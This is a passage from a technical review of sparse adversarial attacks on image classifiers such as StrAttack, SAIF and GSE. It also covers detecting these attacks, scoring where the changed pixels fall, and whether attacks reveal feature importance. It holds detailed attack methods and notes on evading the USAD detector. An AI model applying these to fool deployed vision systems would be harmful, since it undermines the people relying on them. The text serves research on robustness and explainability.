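| 1.01 | 1, and two changes below 10⁻¹² | 1.00 |

In this simple case, sparsity keeps increasing as p falls towards 1.

Duhme and colleagues tested nine image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. Five are convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, VGG-16 and VGG-19). The other four are transformers (the Vision Transformers ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, and two Swin Transformers), which divide an image into patches and compute how each patch relates to others. They trained the classifiers further on each of four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs of 102 kinds of flower, and German traffic signs. They attacked every combination of classifier and dataset with p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, and also with p = 1.01, then repeated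 the attacks on adversarially trained versions of the classifiers.

A budget of 12 means something different for each p, so using the same budget for every p would not have given a fair comparison. Duhme and colleagues instead chose a budget for each network, dataset and p that reduced accuracy to a third of its normal value. For example, a network that is normally 90% accurate would be 30% accurate under every attack, though the perturbations could differ in shape.

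Averaged over networks and datasets, both the Gini index and the Hoyer measure peak at around p = 1.3, not at p = 1. Duhme and colleagues describe this peak as the highest point of the curve specifically for adversarially trained networks, so a value nearer to 1 may do equally well on ordinary networks. They also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. The averages therefore show where sparsity rises and falls, but a peak could correspond to a small difference in the original values.

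They also measured smoothness, meaning how similar the change in one pixel is to the changes around it, because smooth perturbations are harder to see. Two of their three measures are based on how much the perturbation changes when it is blurred, and the third on the error in predicting each pixel's change from its neighbours. Smoothness generally increases with p but levels off at about p = 1.4, while sparsity falls fastest between 1.4 and 1.8.

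To find the best compromise, Duhme and colleagues chose the p that maximised the lowest of the five rescaled measures. This was about 1.3 for the convolutional networks and mostly 1.4 to 1.5 for the transformers, which varied more. They recommend values between 1.3 and 1.5, which suit an attacker who wants a perturbation that is both sparse and smooth. An L0 attack is the better choice if the only goal is to change as few pixels as possible.

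When p is close to 1, attacks on the transformers, especially the two Vision Transformers, change a larger share of the pixels than attacks on the convolutional networks. Duhme and colleagues conclude that transformers are inherently more robust to attacks with small p. How they set the budgets probably contributes to the pixel counts, because a more robust network needs a larger budget before its accuracy falls to a third. The box limits how far each entry can move, so a larger budget has to spread over more pixels.

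### What the norm explains and what the solver explains

Duhme and colleagues needed two solvers because L1-APGD works only for p = 1, and their adaptive Frank-Wolfe attack, Auto-Frank-Wolfe, works only for p above 1. The lowest value of p at which Auto-Frank-Wolfe ran reliably was 1.01.

Moving from p = 1 to p = 1.01 hardly changes the norm. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the two norms of any perturbation differ by at most about 13%. Yet sparsity and smoothness both jump. Measured by the number of changed pixels, L1-APGD's perturbations are less sparse than Auto-Frank-Wolfe's on most of the networks, with or without adversarial training. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the counts are clear. Since the norm is almost the same, most of the jump must come from the solver.

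Auto-Frank-Wolfe's low counts at p = 1.01 are probably partly due to numerical rounding. In exact arithmetic, the best step for this p changes every entry whose gradient isn't zero. But most of the changes are so small, like those below 10⁻¹² in the linear example, that adding them to a pixel value in ordinary floating-point precision leaves the value unchanged.

The fall in sparsity from p = 1.3 to p = 2 is better evidence about the norm, because the same solver produced all of those perturbations and the linear example predicts the same trend. The evidence is weakest between p = 1.01 and p = 1.3. The solver is the same there too, but it becomes unstable as p approaches 1, and a less effective attack needs a larger budget to do the same damage, which usually means changing more pixels. The lower sparsity near p = 1 could therefore come from the norm, the solver's instability or both.

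The experiment therefore shows that L1-APGD, at the budgets Duhme and colleagues used, doesn't find the sparsest perturbations, but not that L1 is a worse choice than p = 1.3 for finding them. A Frank-Wolfe attack at exactly p = 1 would help to separate the two explanations, and earlier L1 attacks have used Frank-Wolfe steps.

### Fewer changed pixels are easier to see

The fewer pixels an attack changes, the more it usually has to change each one. In one of Croce and Hein's examples, CornerSearch altered 0.04% of a photograph's pixels, but the altered pixels stand out as brightly coloured dots. Limiting every change to the same small amount doesn't always hide the attack, because even a slight change is visible in a clear sky.

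Their remedy is to let each pixel change only as much as its surroundings can hide. For each colour value, they compute the standard deviation of that value and its two neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically, and take the square root of the smaller result. Call this s. The new value must have the form

(1 + λs) × the original value, with λ between −κ and κ.

If the smaller standard deviation is 0.09, for example, s is 0.3. With κ = 0.4, a value of 0.6 can change by at most 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.072. In a flat area s is 0, so nothing can change there. Nothing can change along a straight horizontal or vertical edge either, because the colours don't vary in one of the two directions. All three colours of a pixel share the same λ, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps roughly the same hue.

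These limits make the attack much weaker. With 10 pixels and no limit on the colours, CornerSearch reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.2%. Under the new limits, the best attack, a version of PGD₀, reduced it only to 27.6% with 100 pixels. The hidden version of CornerSearch reduced accuracy only to 52.4%, though it usually changed far fewer pixels than it was allowed to.

### Detecting sparse attacks

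Software can also detect sparse attacks without looking for odd pixels. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a set of known clean images, using the values in the classifier's last layer before the logits. One statistic measures whether these values are more or less spread out than usual across the batch. Another measures how the values change when random noise is added to each image, because attacked images often lie close to a decision boundary. The detector combines the two statistics and raises an alarm if the batch differs from the clean set by more than chance would explain, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

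On CIFAR-10, they tested USAD against L1-APGD with budgets of 10, 20 and 30, and against Sparse-PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. USAD flagged every batch in nearly all of these settings, and its detection rate dropped only slightly at the smallest L1 budget. The spread statistic accounted for most of the L1-APGD detections. At a budget of 10, it caught 97.7% of batches by itself, while the noise statistic caught 23.1%.

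The detector tests whole batches, so it can't identify which image was altered, and a harmless change in the kind of images it receives can cause a false alarm. Mixing in clean images also makes an attack harder to detect. In a test with a dense attack and batches of 50, USAD flagged every batch when all the images were attacked, but only 35% of batches when four in five images were clean. An attacker who knows about the detector can also design perturbations to evade it. In another test with dense attacks, this reduced the detection rate for batches of 10 images from 100% to 81.8%, though Zhou and colleagues still detected every batch of 30.

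## Where the changed pixels lie

If sparse attacks change the pixels a classifier depends on, those pixels should fall on the object more often than by chance. Researchers have checked this by eye and by comparing the changed pixels with maps of the image regions the network uses as evidence, and with boxes that people drew around the objects.

Modas and colleagues inspected the changed pixels by eye. In CIFAR-10 pictures of animals, SparseFool often altered the same features around the head, such as the eyes, ears and nose. Other changes looked like parts of the wrong class, such as wings or a tail when the label went from bird to plane, or antlers around the head when the new label was deer. On ImageNet animals, the changes also gathered near the head, but in no consistent pattern, and they often spread to other parts of the picture. Modas and colleagues did not count how often any of this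 happened, and someone who knows that the new label is deer can easily see antlers in a dozen altered pixels.

### Changing patches instead of single pixels

Whole patches are easier to compare with the content of a picture than scattered dots. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, divide the image into square patches and penalise changes patch by patch. Their attack, StrAttack, minimises

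f(x + δ, t) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ Σ ‖δ_G‖₂

inside the box, with an upper limit on every single change. Here f is the Carlini-Wagner loss for target class t, and δ_G is the part of the perturbation that lies in patch G. The last term takes the L2 norm within each patch and adds these norms up, so it acts on patches as the L1 norm acts on entries. It tends to leave most patches unchanged, but it has no preference for zeros inside a patch that does change.

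A grouped version of soft thresholding handles this term. If a patch's norm is larger than the threshold, it multiplies all the changes in the patch by (1 − threshold/norm). Otherwise, it sets them to zero. The table shows two patches of two entries each, with a threshold of 0.2.

| Patch | Proposed changes | L2 norm | After grouped thresholding | After ordinary soft thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
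| A | 0.48, 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.288, 0.084 | 0.28, 0 |
| B | 0.12, 0.16 | 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the grouped version, the change of 0.14 survives because it has a large neighbour, while the bigger change of 0.16 disappears.

No simple step handles the loss, both penalties and both limits at once, so Xu and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps several copies of the perturbation. One copy handles the loss, one the squared L2 term, one the patch penalty and one the limits. Each copy can be updated exactly once a linear approximation replaces the loss, and extra terms push the copies towards the same values. A final stage sets the smallest changes to zero, holds them there and optimises the rest again without the patch penalty.

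The patches measure 2 by 2 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 13 by 13 on ImageNet, where a 299 by 299 image contains 529 of them. The table gives the average number of entries each attack changed when the target class was random. Both attacks succeeded every time.

| Dataset | Entries in the image | Carlini-Wagner | StrAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 493 | 119 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2,956 | 487 |
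| ImageNet | 268,203 | 263,140 | 52,328 |

StrAttack changes about a fifth of an ImageNet picture, which is sparse only compared with Carlini-Wagner. Trimming a Carlini-Wagner perturbation to the same number of changes doesn't work as well. When Xu and colleagues did this by keeping the largest changes, only 6.7% of the altered images still fooled the network.

Their examples resemble those from SparseFool. In a picture of an ostrich that the network mislabelled "unicycle", the altered patches follow the shape of a unicycle's frame. In a picture of a goose mislabelled "sorrel" (a horse), they lie on the goose's head.

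### Comparing the changes with a map of the network's evidence

To put a number on this, Xu and colleagues defined an interpretability score. They take a map that rates each pixel, keep the pixels above some threshold as a region, and compute

L2 norm of the changes inside the region ÷ L2 norm of all the changes.

The score is 1 if every change lies inside the region and 0 if none does. When the regions came from class activation maps of the correct label, StrAttack averaged 0.77 over 500 ImageNet images and Carlini-Wagner averaged 0.65.

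These scores are ratios of L2 norms, so they are higher than the share of the squared change that lies in the region. That share is the square of the score, which is 59% for a score of 0.77 and 42% for 0.65. The chance level is also high. If the region covers 30% of the picture, an evenly spread perturbation has 30% of its squared change there and scores √0.3, or 0.55.

Xu and colleagues don't give the size of the regions in this test, though they used the top 30% of the map in later work. If they used 30% here too, Carlini-Wagner put about 1.4 times as much squared change in the region as an evenly spread change would, and StrAttack put in about twice as much. If the regions covered half the picture, an evenly spread change would score 0.71, which is higher than Carlini-Wagner's score and not far below StrAttack's.

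Xu and colleagues also computed the score with Papernot and colleagues' saliency map, restricted to the target and correct classes. StrAttack scored higher than Carlini-Wagner at every threshold from the 30th to the 90th percentile of the map, although Xu and colleagues concede that the improvement looks small.

This map is a weaker test than the activation map. It comes from the same kind of gradient that guides the attack, so some agreement is inevitable. It also assigns zero to any entry where darkening would raise the target's logit and lower the correct class's. That made sense for Papernot and colleagues' attack on digits, which only brightened pixels, but StrAttack can also darken them. If half of the useful changes in a picture are darkenings of the same size as the brightenings, even a perturbation made up entirely of useful changes scores at most 0.71.

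### Weakening one class and strengthening another

A targeted attack has two jobs, and it may do them in different places. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, separated the two by undoing a successful attack one patch at a time. They restored the original pixels in a single 13 by 13 patch, left the rest of the perturbation in place, and recorded how much the correct class's logit rose and how much the target's fell. They then computed

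r = log₂(fall in the target's logit ÷ rise in the correct class's logit).

If restoring a patch lowers the target's logit by 2 and raises the correct class's by 0.5, r is log₂(2/0.5) = 2. Xu and colleagues say that a patch mainly promotes the target if r is above 1, mainly suppresses the correct class if r is below −1, and does both if r is in between. If restoring the patch instead raises the target's logit or lowers the correct class's, they replace that change with a tiny positive number so that the ratio is always defined.

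In one example, a Carlini-Wagner attack makes a network label a Japanese spaniel "bullfrog". The patches that suppress the original label lie on the dog's face, while those that promote "bullfrog" lie where the activation map for that class is strongest in the altered picture. When the target changes to "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer", the promoting patches move. In several pictures of a bald eagle relabelled "hen", most patches on the eagle both suppress the original label and promote the new one, as you might expect when the two classes look alike and the evidence for both comes from the same place.

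Restoring patches is a better test than comparing a perturbation with a map, because it measures how each part of the change affects the output. But it measures each effect only with all the other changes in place, so if either of two patches could produce the same effect without the other, both would appear unimportant.

Xu and colleagues also used the test to discard changes that had little effect. They ranked the patches by their combined effect on the two logits, dropped the weakest, which together made up 30% of the total, and ran each attack again on the remaining patches. The table gives averages over 5,000 ImageNet images for a ResNet-101.

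| Attack | Entries changed, before | Entries changed, after | L2, before | L2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient sign | 266,031 | 61,055 | 2.63 | 1.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 268,117 | 21,103 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Elastic-net | 66,584 | 20,147 | 1.52 | 1.23 |
| StrAttack | 30,823 | 18,744 | 1.25 | 1.13 |

The last three attacks still succeeded every time, and the iterated gradient-sign attack succeeded on 96.7% of pictures. Carlini-Wagner needed only about 42 of the 529 patches, with an L2 norm 4% larger than before. So a dense perturbation can change almost every pixel even when changing a small part of the picture would be enough. The three attacks end up with similar numbers of entries, but the table doesn't show whether they change the same patches.

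The elastic-net row gives a mean of 66,584 changed entries, far more than the median of 460 that Cinà and colleagues found on a smaller network. The settings differ, since the attacks in the table are targeted and the table gives means. Most of the 66,584 changes are also tiny. Their L1 norm is 42.6, an average of about a sixth of one step on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase many of them.

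In another test, Xu and colleagues allowed changes only where the activation map for the correct class was strongest. For a flatworm image relabelled "knot", this restriction raised the largest L2 change in any patch from 0.25 to 1.2. They explain that the attack could no longer change the areas where it had been adding evidence for "knot". This is only one example, but it suggests why a targeted perturbation wouldn't lie entirely on the original object.

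Xu and colleagues also computed the interpretability score for four attacks, using the top 30% of each of three kinds of map. StrAttack scored highest and the iterated gradient-sign attack lowest, both on maps for the correct label in the original picture and on maps for the target label in the altered one. The target-label result is less informative because the perturbation itself created most of the evidence in those maps.

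### Obscuring and leading noise

Lin and colleagues draw much the same distinction for far sparser perturbations. They call a change "obscuring noise" if it stops the classifier from recognising the true class, and "leading noise" if it steers the classifier towards the target. They identified the two kinds by examining adversarial examples with the fewest changes their attack could find. Their panda picture has only four changed entries, so you could apply Xu and colleagues' test to each entry separately and see which logit it moves.

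The attack begins with a dense perturbation δ from the iterated gradient-sign method and gives every entry a weight w. It then minimises the classification loss for the wrong label plus λ times the number of positive weights. Negative weights count as zero, because they would reverse a change that helped the dense attack.

Like any count, this one gives gradient descent no slope to follow. For a single weight it steps from 0 to 1, and Lin and colleagues replace the slope of that step with a narrow bell curve,

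exp(−(w/a)²) / (|a|√π).

As *a* shrinks towards zero, the curve approaches the true slope of the step, but a very narrow curve gives most weights no gradient, which makes optimisation harder. The attack also switches off more entries by subtracting a fixed amount from every weight before checking which are positive.

The last stage can affect where the changes lie. To keep the altered image valid, Lin and colleagues multiply each surviving change by min(x, 1 − x)/ε, where x is the original value and ε is the limit on the dense perturbation. No entry can then change by more than its distance from the nearer end of the brightness range. In the earlier image with values 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, the largest possible changes are 0.1, 0.5 and 0. An entry that is fully dark or fully bright can't change at all, even though it could move a whole unit in one direction and still be valid.

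This formula restricts the attack to pixels with intermediate values, regardless of the classifier. The effect should be strongest on MNIST, where the background is pure black. Every change to an MNIST image would have to fall on a grey pixel, and most grey pixels lie along the edges of the digit's strokes. A picture of the perturbation would therefore appear to show that the network relies on outlines, whether or not it does.

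### A mask with a limited sum

In *SAIF*, Imtiaz and colleagues separate the location of the changes from their size, as Sparse-PGD does. The perturbation is s ⊙ p, where p holds a change of at most ε for every entry and s is a mask with values between 0 and 1. An L1 limit keeps the sum of s at k or less. The attack updates both s and p with Frank-Wolfe steps. Each step moves s towards a mask that is 1 at up to k entries, chosen where increasing the mask would help the attack most, and moves p towards changes that all have size ε. The attack shortens the step until the loss improves.

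A mask with a sum of k can have more than k non-zero entries, for example 2k entries at 0.5. Since each step blends in a new set of k entries, the number of non-zero entries may gradually grow. Imtiaz and colleagues therefore report success rates for perturbations with at most k non-zero entries.

With k = 100 and changes of any size allowed within the valid pixel range, untargeted SAIF fooled Inception-v3 on all 5,000 ImageNet pictures tested. SparseFool fooled it on 32.1% of them and GreedyFool, another sparse attack, on 35.3%. SAIF took about 15 seconds per picture and SparseFool about 20.

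Imtiaz and colleagues also compare SAIF with AutoAttack, the standard test with dense attacks. Both reached 100% success when each change was limited to 10, 100 or 255 on the brightness scale. AutoAttack changed about 98% of the picture in all three cases, while SAIF changed 1.12%, 0.07% and 0.037%. SAIF's percentages are its limits of 3,000, 200 and 100 entries divided by the picture's 268,203 entries, so they are shares of entries, not pixels. The contrast is unsurprising because AutoAttack was limited only in the size of each change (L∞), not in how many entries it changed.

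Imtiaz and colleagues inspected SAIF's changes by eye and report that they mostly fall on meaningful parts of a picture. In pictures of animals, the changes gathered on the face when the target class was another animal and tended to fall on the body when it was an inanimate object.

### An overlap score that mixes size with location

To measure location, Imtiaz and colleagues used the boxes that people had drawn around the objects in ImageNet pictures. They consider these more reliable than class activation maps, which sometimes miss the object. Their score is

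changed pixels inside the box ÷ (pixels in the box + changed pixels outside it).

Researchers use intersection over union (IoU) to judge whether a predicted box matches a true one. On ResNet-50, untargeted SAIF had an IoU of 0.126 and targeted SAIF 0.118. SparseFool and TSAA, an attack that uses a trained generator, both scored 0.006, and GreedyFool scored 0.001.

The score works for comparing two boxes of similar size, but not for comparing a box with a few scattered pixels. Its numerator can't exceed the number of changed pixels, and its denominator can't be smaller than the area of the box. The score therefore can't exceed the number of changed pixels divided by the area of the box, even if every changed pixel lies inside the box. The table shows this limit for a picture of 50,000 pixels with an object box of 12,500 pixels, a quarter of the picture.

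| Changed pixels | Where they are | Changed pixels inside the box | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | all on the object | 100 | 0.008 |
| 100 | at random | 25 | 0.002 |
| 2,000 | all on the object | 2,000 | 0.160 |
| 2,000 | at random | 500 | 0.036 |
| 50,000 | everywhere | 12,500 | 0.250 |

By this measure, 2,000 random pixels score more than four times as high as 100 pixels that all lie on the object, and a perturbation that changes the whole picture scores highest. AutoAttack, which changes 98% of the picture, would therefore score higher than SAIF on any picture where the object fills a quarter of the frame.

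The gap between SAIF and SparseFool could therefore come entirely from the number of changed pixels. SparseFool stops as soon as the label changes, usually after about 100 pixels on ImageNet, while SAIF keeps using its allowance. For this test, that allowance is k = 2,000 in the text but k = 200 in the table's caption. If 2,000 pixels all lay on the object, SAIF's score of 0.126 would imply a box of about 15,900 pixels. A hundred pixels inside the same box would score 0.006, which is what SparseFool got. The result is therefore compatible with both attacks placing every change on the object.

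The allowance of 200 is hard to reconcile with the score. Even if every change were on the object, the box could contain only about 1,600 pixels, equivalent to a 40 by 40 square in a 299 by 299 picture. Few ImageNet objects are that small. The larger allowance is more plausible, though it also requires fairly small boxes, less than a fifth of the picture. An average can be misleading here, since a few tiny objects or a mask with more than k non-zero entries would raise it.

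The comparison between the two versions of SAIF is fairer, because they have the same allowance. The untargeted version scores higher, which Imtiaz and colleagues attribute to the fact that it only has to weaken the correct class, while the targeted version must also add features of the new one. This explanation agrees with the work on promotion and suppression. But the difference is only 0.008, and the paper does not report how much the score varies from picture to picture.

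### Clusters that the attack builds itself

*GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) obtains compact patches without dividing the image in advance. The attack first selects which pixels may change, then computes the changes.

To choose the pixels, it penalises the sum of the square roots of the absolute changes. A change of 0.25 costs 0.5 and a change of 0.01 costs 0.1, so making a change 25 times larger costs only five times as much. This favours a few large changes even more strongly than L1 does. After every iteration, the attack blurs a map of the pixels changed so far and adjusts each pixel's penalty:

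- Near a changed pixel, it divides the penalty by 1 plus the blurred value. For a blurred value of 0.5, the penalty falls by a third.
- Everywhere else, it divides the penalty by a number below 1. On ImageNet this is 0.9, which raises the penalty by 11% each time.

Changes spread outwards from where they began. After 50 iterations on ImageNet, or 30 on CIFAR-10, the attack keeps only the pixels whose penalty is lower than at the start. It then searches for the best changes to those pixels, with a penalty on the L2 norm of the changes.

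The table gives averages for untargeted attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images. GSE and StrAttack both succeeded every time. A cluster is a connected group of changed pixels.

| Network | Attack | Pixels changed | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | GSE | 1,629 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50 | StrAttack | 7,265 | 15.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | GSE | 941 | 5.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | StrAttack | 3,589 | 10.8 |

On ResNet-50, GSE changed 1.8% of the pixels in a 299 by 299 image. (The paper's text gives 0.5%, which doesn't match the pixel count.) Targeted attacks with random targets changed far more pixels on the same network, with averages of 12,014 for GSE, or 13.4% of the image, and 15,071 for StrAttack.

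Sadiku and colleagues use the interpretability score with the two-class saliency map to measure explainability. In their plots, GSE scores higher than StrAttack and the other group-sparse attack they tested on ImageNet, most clearly when the region contains only the highest-rated pixels. The group-sparse attacks also score higher than PGD₀ and Sparse-RS, which limit the number of changed pixels without grouping them. Sadiku and colleagues conclude that GSE concentrates on the most salient regions. However, this map leaves out pixels that would be useful to darken. It also uses the same gradients as the attacks, so a high score partly means that an attack follows the gradient closely. For class activation maps, they show examples where the changes cover the highlighted areas, but give no average.

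Another experiment varied the number of iterations for choosing pixels from 10 to 100, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The average number of clusters fell from 16.3 to 4.4, while the number of changed pixels rose only from 1,260 to 1,433. The L2 norm was 1.44 at both 10 and 100 iterations, and every attack succeeded. By adjusting the settings, an attacker can therefore fool the same network with about 16 scattered clusters or about four larger ones, with changes of similar overall size.

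Heshmati and colleagues' attack, ATOS, can also group a pixel's colour values together and group neighbouring pixels. They describe its grouped perturbations as counterfactual explanations, in which features of the target class replace the regions that defined the original class. That description fits the unicycle frame and the antlers better than it fits an untargeted attack, which has no target class.

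### The object's share of the image

The studies broadly agree that sparse changes gather on the object, often on an animal's head, and that targeted attacks also alter places that suit the new label. Much of the support consists of selected pictures, and the scores lack a chance level. A simple measure would supply one:

share of the changed pixels that lie on the object ÷ object's share of the image.

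The share of changed pixels that lie on the object, divided by the object's share of the image, averages 1 under random placement, however many pixels change. For the five perturbations in the table of overlap scores, this ratio is 4, 1, 4, 1 and 1. It therefore distinguishes perturbations concentrated on the object from those that overlap it only because they change many pixels. For a perturbation with thousands of minute changes, the share of the squared change is a better numerator than the share of pixels. The figures of 1.4 for Carlini-Wagner and 2 for StrAttack are ratios of this kind, but they use the activation map's region instead of the object and assume that the region covers 30% of the image.

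The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the object's share of the image. An object that fills 80% of the frame allows at most 1.25, so close-ups reveal little about whether an attack concentrates on the object, and researchers should report them separately. Photographers also tend to put the subject near the centre, so an attack that favoured the centre for an unrelated reason, such as how the network processes image borders, would get a ratio above 1 without responding to the object. Researchers could estimate this effect by also scoring each perturbation against the box from a different picture.

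## Whether a sparse perturbation measures feature importance

Suppose an attack flips a label by changing ten pixels, and all ten lie on the dog in the picture. The classifier may still have recognised the dog by other pixels. Whether the ten are "important" depends on which of three properties you mean:

- Sensitivity is how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. A gradient saliency map shows sensitivity.
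- Support is how much a feature's present value contributes to the present answer. One way to test for it is to ask which features would guarantee the answer if you held them fixed and let all the others vary.
- Minimal change concerns the smallest set of features that can overturn the answer.

A sparse attack searches for a minimal change to the input. In the earlier example with the box constraint, the L1 solution first changed the entry that contributed least to the score. Even for a linear classifier, then, the entries changed by a minimal perturbation can differ from those that contribute most to the score.

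Sensitivity and minimal change agree if the network is linear between the original image and the altered one. The smallest L2 perturbation then ranks the pixels in the same order as a gradient map, as Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) point out in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*. Sparse attacks usually change pixels too much for the network to stay linear.

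### A vote among three features

The table shows three rules for a classifier with three inputs, each 0 or 1. All three rules output "yes" when every input is 1.

| Rule for answering "yes" | Smallest sets that overturn the answer | Smallest sets that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| All three are 1 | any one | all three |
| At least two are 1 | any two | any two |
| At least one is 1 | all three | any one |

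All three features matter equally under every rule, because you can swap any two of them without affecting the answer. Yet the sparsest attack changes one, two or three of them, depending on the rule. Under the majority rule in the middle row, any two features are enough to explain the answer, and changing any two overturns it. A single attack therefore changes only two of the three equally important features, and the algorithm's tie-breaking determines which two. Anyone who reads the result as a map of importance will wrongly conclude that the third feature doesn't matter.

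Testing one feature at a time gives yet another result. It finds all three features under the top rule and none under the other two.

### Why an attack might reveal importance

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) argue in *CAMERAS* for using attacks to check importance. Their method, also called CAMERAS, computes detailed saliency maps by enlarging the image in several steps, up to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, and combining the activations and gradients of the last convolutional layer, averaged over those steps. They propose checking such a map by comparing it pixel by pixel with an adversarial perturbation. An attack is designed to find the smallest change to the pixels that changes the prediction most, and they argue that a saliency map has the same objective.

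They also used their maps to guide an attack, running PGD towards the label with the lowest predicted probability and penalising changes outside the salient regions. On a ResNet-50, over the whole ImageNet validation set, this reduced the size of the perturbation by 56.5% on average while keeping the network's confidence in the wrong label at 99.99%. So an attack can work well by concentrating on the salient regions. But part of the reduction may come from the penalty itself, because nothing in ordinary PGD makes the perturbation smaller than its limit requires. Penalising changes outside a random region of the same size would show how much the map contributes.

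The argument also treats two kinds of importance as one. Jalwana and colleagues want to know how much each pixel supports the prediction, while an attack finds changes that overturn it. For the majority rule, a correct saliency map would rate all three features equally. Comparing that map with one sparse attack would count the third feature's rating as an error.

Another argument comes from counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. In Elliott and colleagues' example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and explains that it would have offered one if they had earned £45,000. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that the penalised objective Szegedy and colleagues used to find adversarial examples can also produce counterfactual explanations. By the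 same reasoning, a change to ten pixels that alters an image's label might seem to explain the original label.

However, the applicant learns only one way to get the loan. Paying off a debt might also have worked, and the explanation doesn't show whether income mattered more than debt. Similarly, a successful attack shows that changing certain pixels to specific values produces a particular label, but ranking those pixels by importance requires a further step.

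### The link between explanations and attacks

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) partly supply this step in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. They define an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees an answer whatever values the other features take, and a counterexample as a minimal set that guarantees a different answer. They prove that any explanation and any counterexample assign different values to at least one feature. Otherwise, an input could contain both, and the classifier would have to give it two answers.

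These explanations hold across all inputs. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) presents the version for a single input, which is closer to an attack on one photograph. A set of features is sufficient if keeping their current values guarantees the current answer, and it is a flipping set if changing their values can change the answer. Every sufficient set must share a feature with every flipping set. Otherwise, you could change the flipping set while holding the sufficient set fixed, and the answer would have to both change and stay the same.

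A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection. For a single input, the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping sets, and vice versa. According to *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023), the same relation holds when the changed input must stay within a fixed distance of the original, as in an attack with a budget. A sufficient set then guarantees the answer only against changes within that distance.

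You can draw two conclusions about sparse attacks from this, and they need different conditions.

Any successful attack shows that every sufficient set includes at least one of the changed pixels. The attack needn't be optimal, since running the classifier on the altered image confirms that the label changed. The result is trivial if the attack changes every pixel, and becomes more informative the fewer it changes. If changing one pixel is enough to flip the label, that pixel belongs to every sufficient set, as *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) proves.

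If the changed pixels form a minimal flipping set, each of them also belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set. This is the best formal support for treating every changed pixel as relevant, but minimality requires that no smaller part of the set can flip the label, whatever values its pixels take. For an attack that changes 11 pixels, you would have to show that none of the 11 possible sets of ten pixels can flip the label. Restoring one pixel and seeing the old label return isn't enough, because the other ten might still flip it with different colours. A failed attack on those ten isn't proof either, because most white-box attacks are heuristic and can miss an adversarial example that exists, as Ignatiev and colleagues note.

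### From one attack to a full explanation

Finding an explanation this way takes many flipping sets. Ignatiev and colleagues' algorithm repeatedly proposes a smallest set of features that blocks every flipping set found so far, and asks an exact solver whether the answer can still change. Adapted to a single input, it could proceed as follows on the majority rule:

1. It starts with no features fixed. The solver overturns the answer by changing the first and second features.
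2. It fixes the first feature, which blocks that change. The solver changes the second and third instead.
3. It fixes only the second feature, which blocks both changes so far. The solver changes the first and third.
4. No single feature blocks all three changes, so it fixes the first and second. The solver proves that the answer can no longer change, and these two features are an explanation.

Even with three features, the algorithm needs three successful attacks and a proof to find one explanation. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, although modern solvers can find it in practice. Checking whether a set is sufficient is also hard, and the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features.

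Ignatiev and colleagues tried the full method on small networks that told a handwritten 5 from a 6. They made every pixel black or white and let only those in a small patch vary. For a picture of a 5 with a 20-pixel patch, any one black pixel in the patch guaranteed the answer "5", and the only counterexample made all 20 white. For a picture of a 6 with a seven-pixel patch, any one white pixel in the patch guaranteed "6", and the network answered "5" only when all seven were black.

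The 5 therefore follows the "at least one" rule, with 20 features instead of three. An attack within the patch has to change every black pixel there, so in this case it shows all the pixels that support the answer. This experiment is very different from attacking an ImageNet photograph, where a sparse attack returns one approximate solution out of an unknown number.

A pixel can also belong to a sufficient set without supporting the label. Fixing the pixels in a sufficient set has to guarantee the label for every valid value of the other pixels, including colours that would never appear there. Suppose a bright green dot in the sky makes a network misclassify a photograph of a plane. The pixel under the dot then belongs to every sufficient set because it must not become green, even if its original blue did nothing to support the label "plane". *SAIF*, which cites the MNIST experiment, describes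 the pixels that its attack changes as the "most vulnerable" in an image, which is a better description than "important".

### Unfamiliar colours and interchangeable pixels

Earlier comparisons showed that the choice of pixels also depends on how far each pixel can move within its allowed range, on the target class and on the solver. None of these factors describes how the classifier reached its original answer.

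Unfamiliar pixel values are a problem because a network's response to them may have little to do with how it handles ordinary photographs. Elliott and colleagues attribute single-pixel attacks to exploding gradients, in which the effect of a small change to the input along some directions can grow exponentially as it passes through the network's layers. To prevent this, they add a penalty on changes to the activations of intermediate layers.

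They tested the result on 2,000 ImageNet pictures by blurring each perturbation, drawing a box around its largest connected region and comparing this with the true box around the object. They counted a picture as an error if the overlap was below a half. With the best threshold for each method, the error rate was 46% for an ordinary L2 perturbation, 43% with the new penalty and 48% for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based form of class activation map. After blurring, even the ordinary attack located objects about as well as this established method, and the penalty reduced the error only slightly. But the test scores only how well a map locates the object, so a map that correctly showed a classifier relying on the background would do badly.

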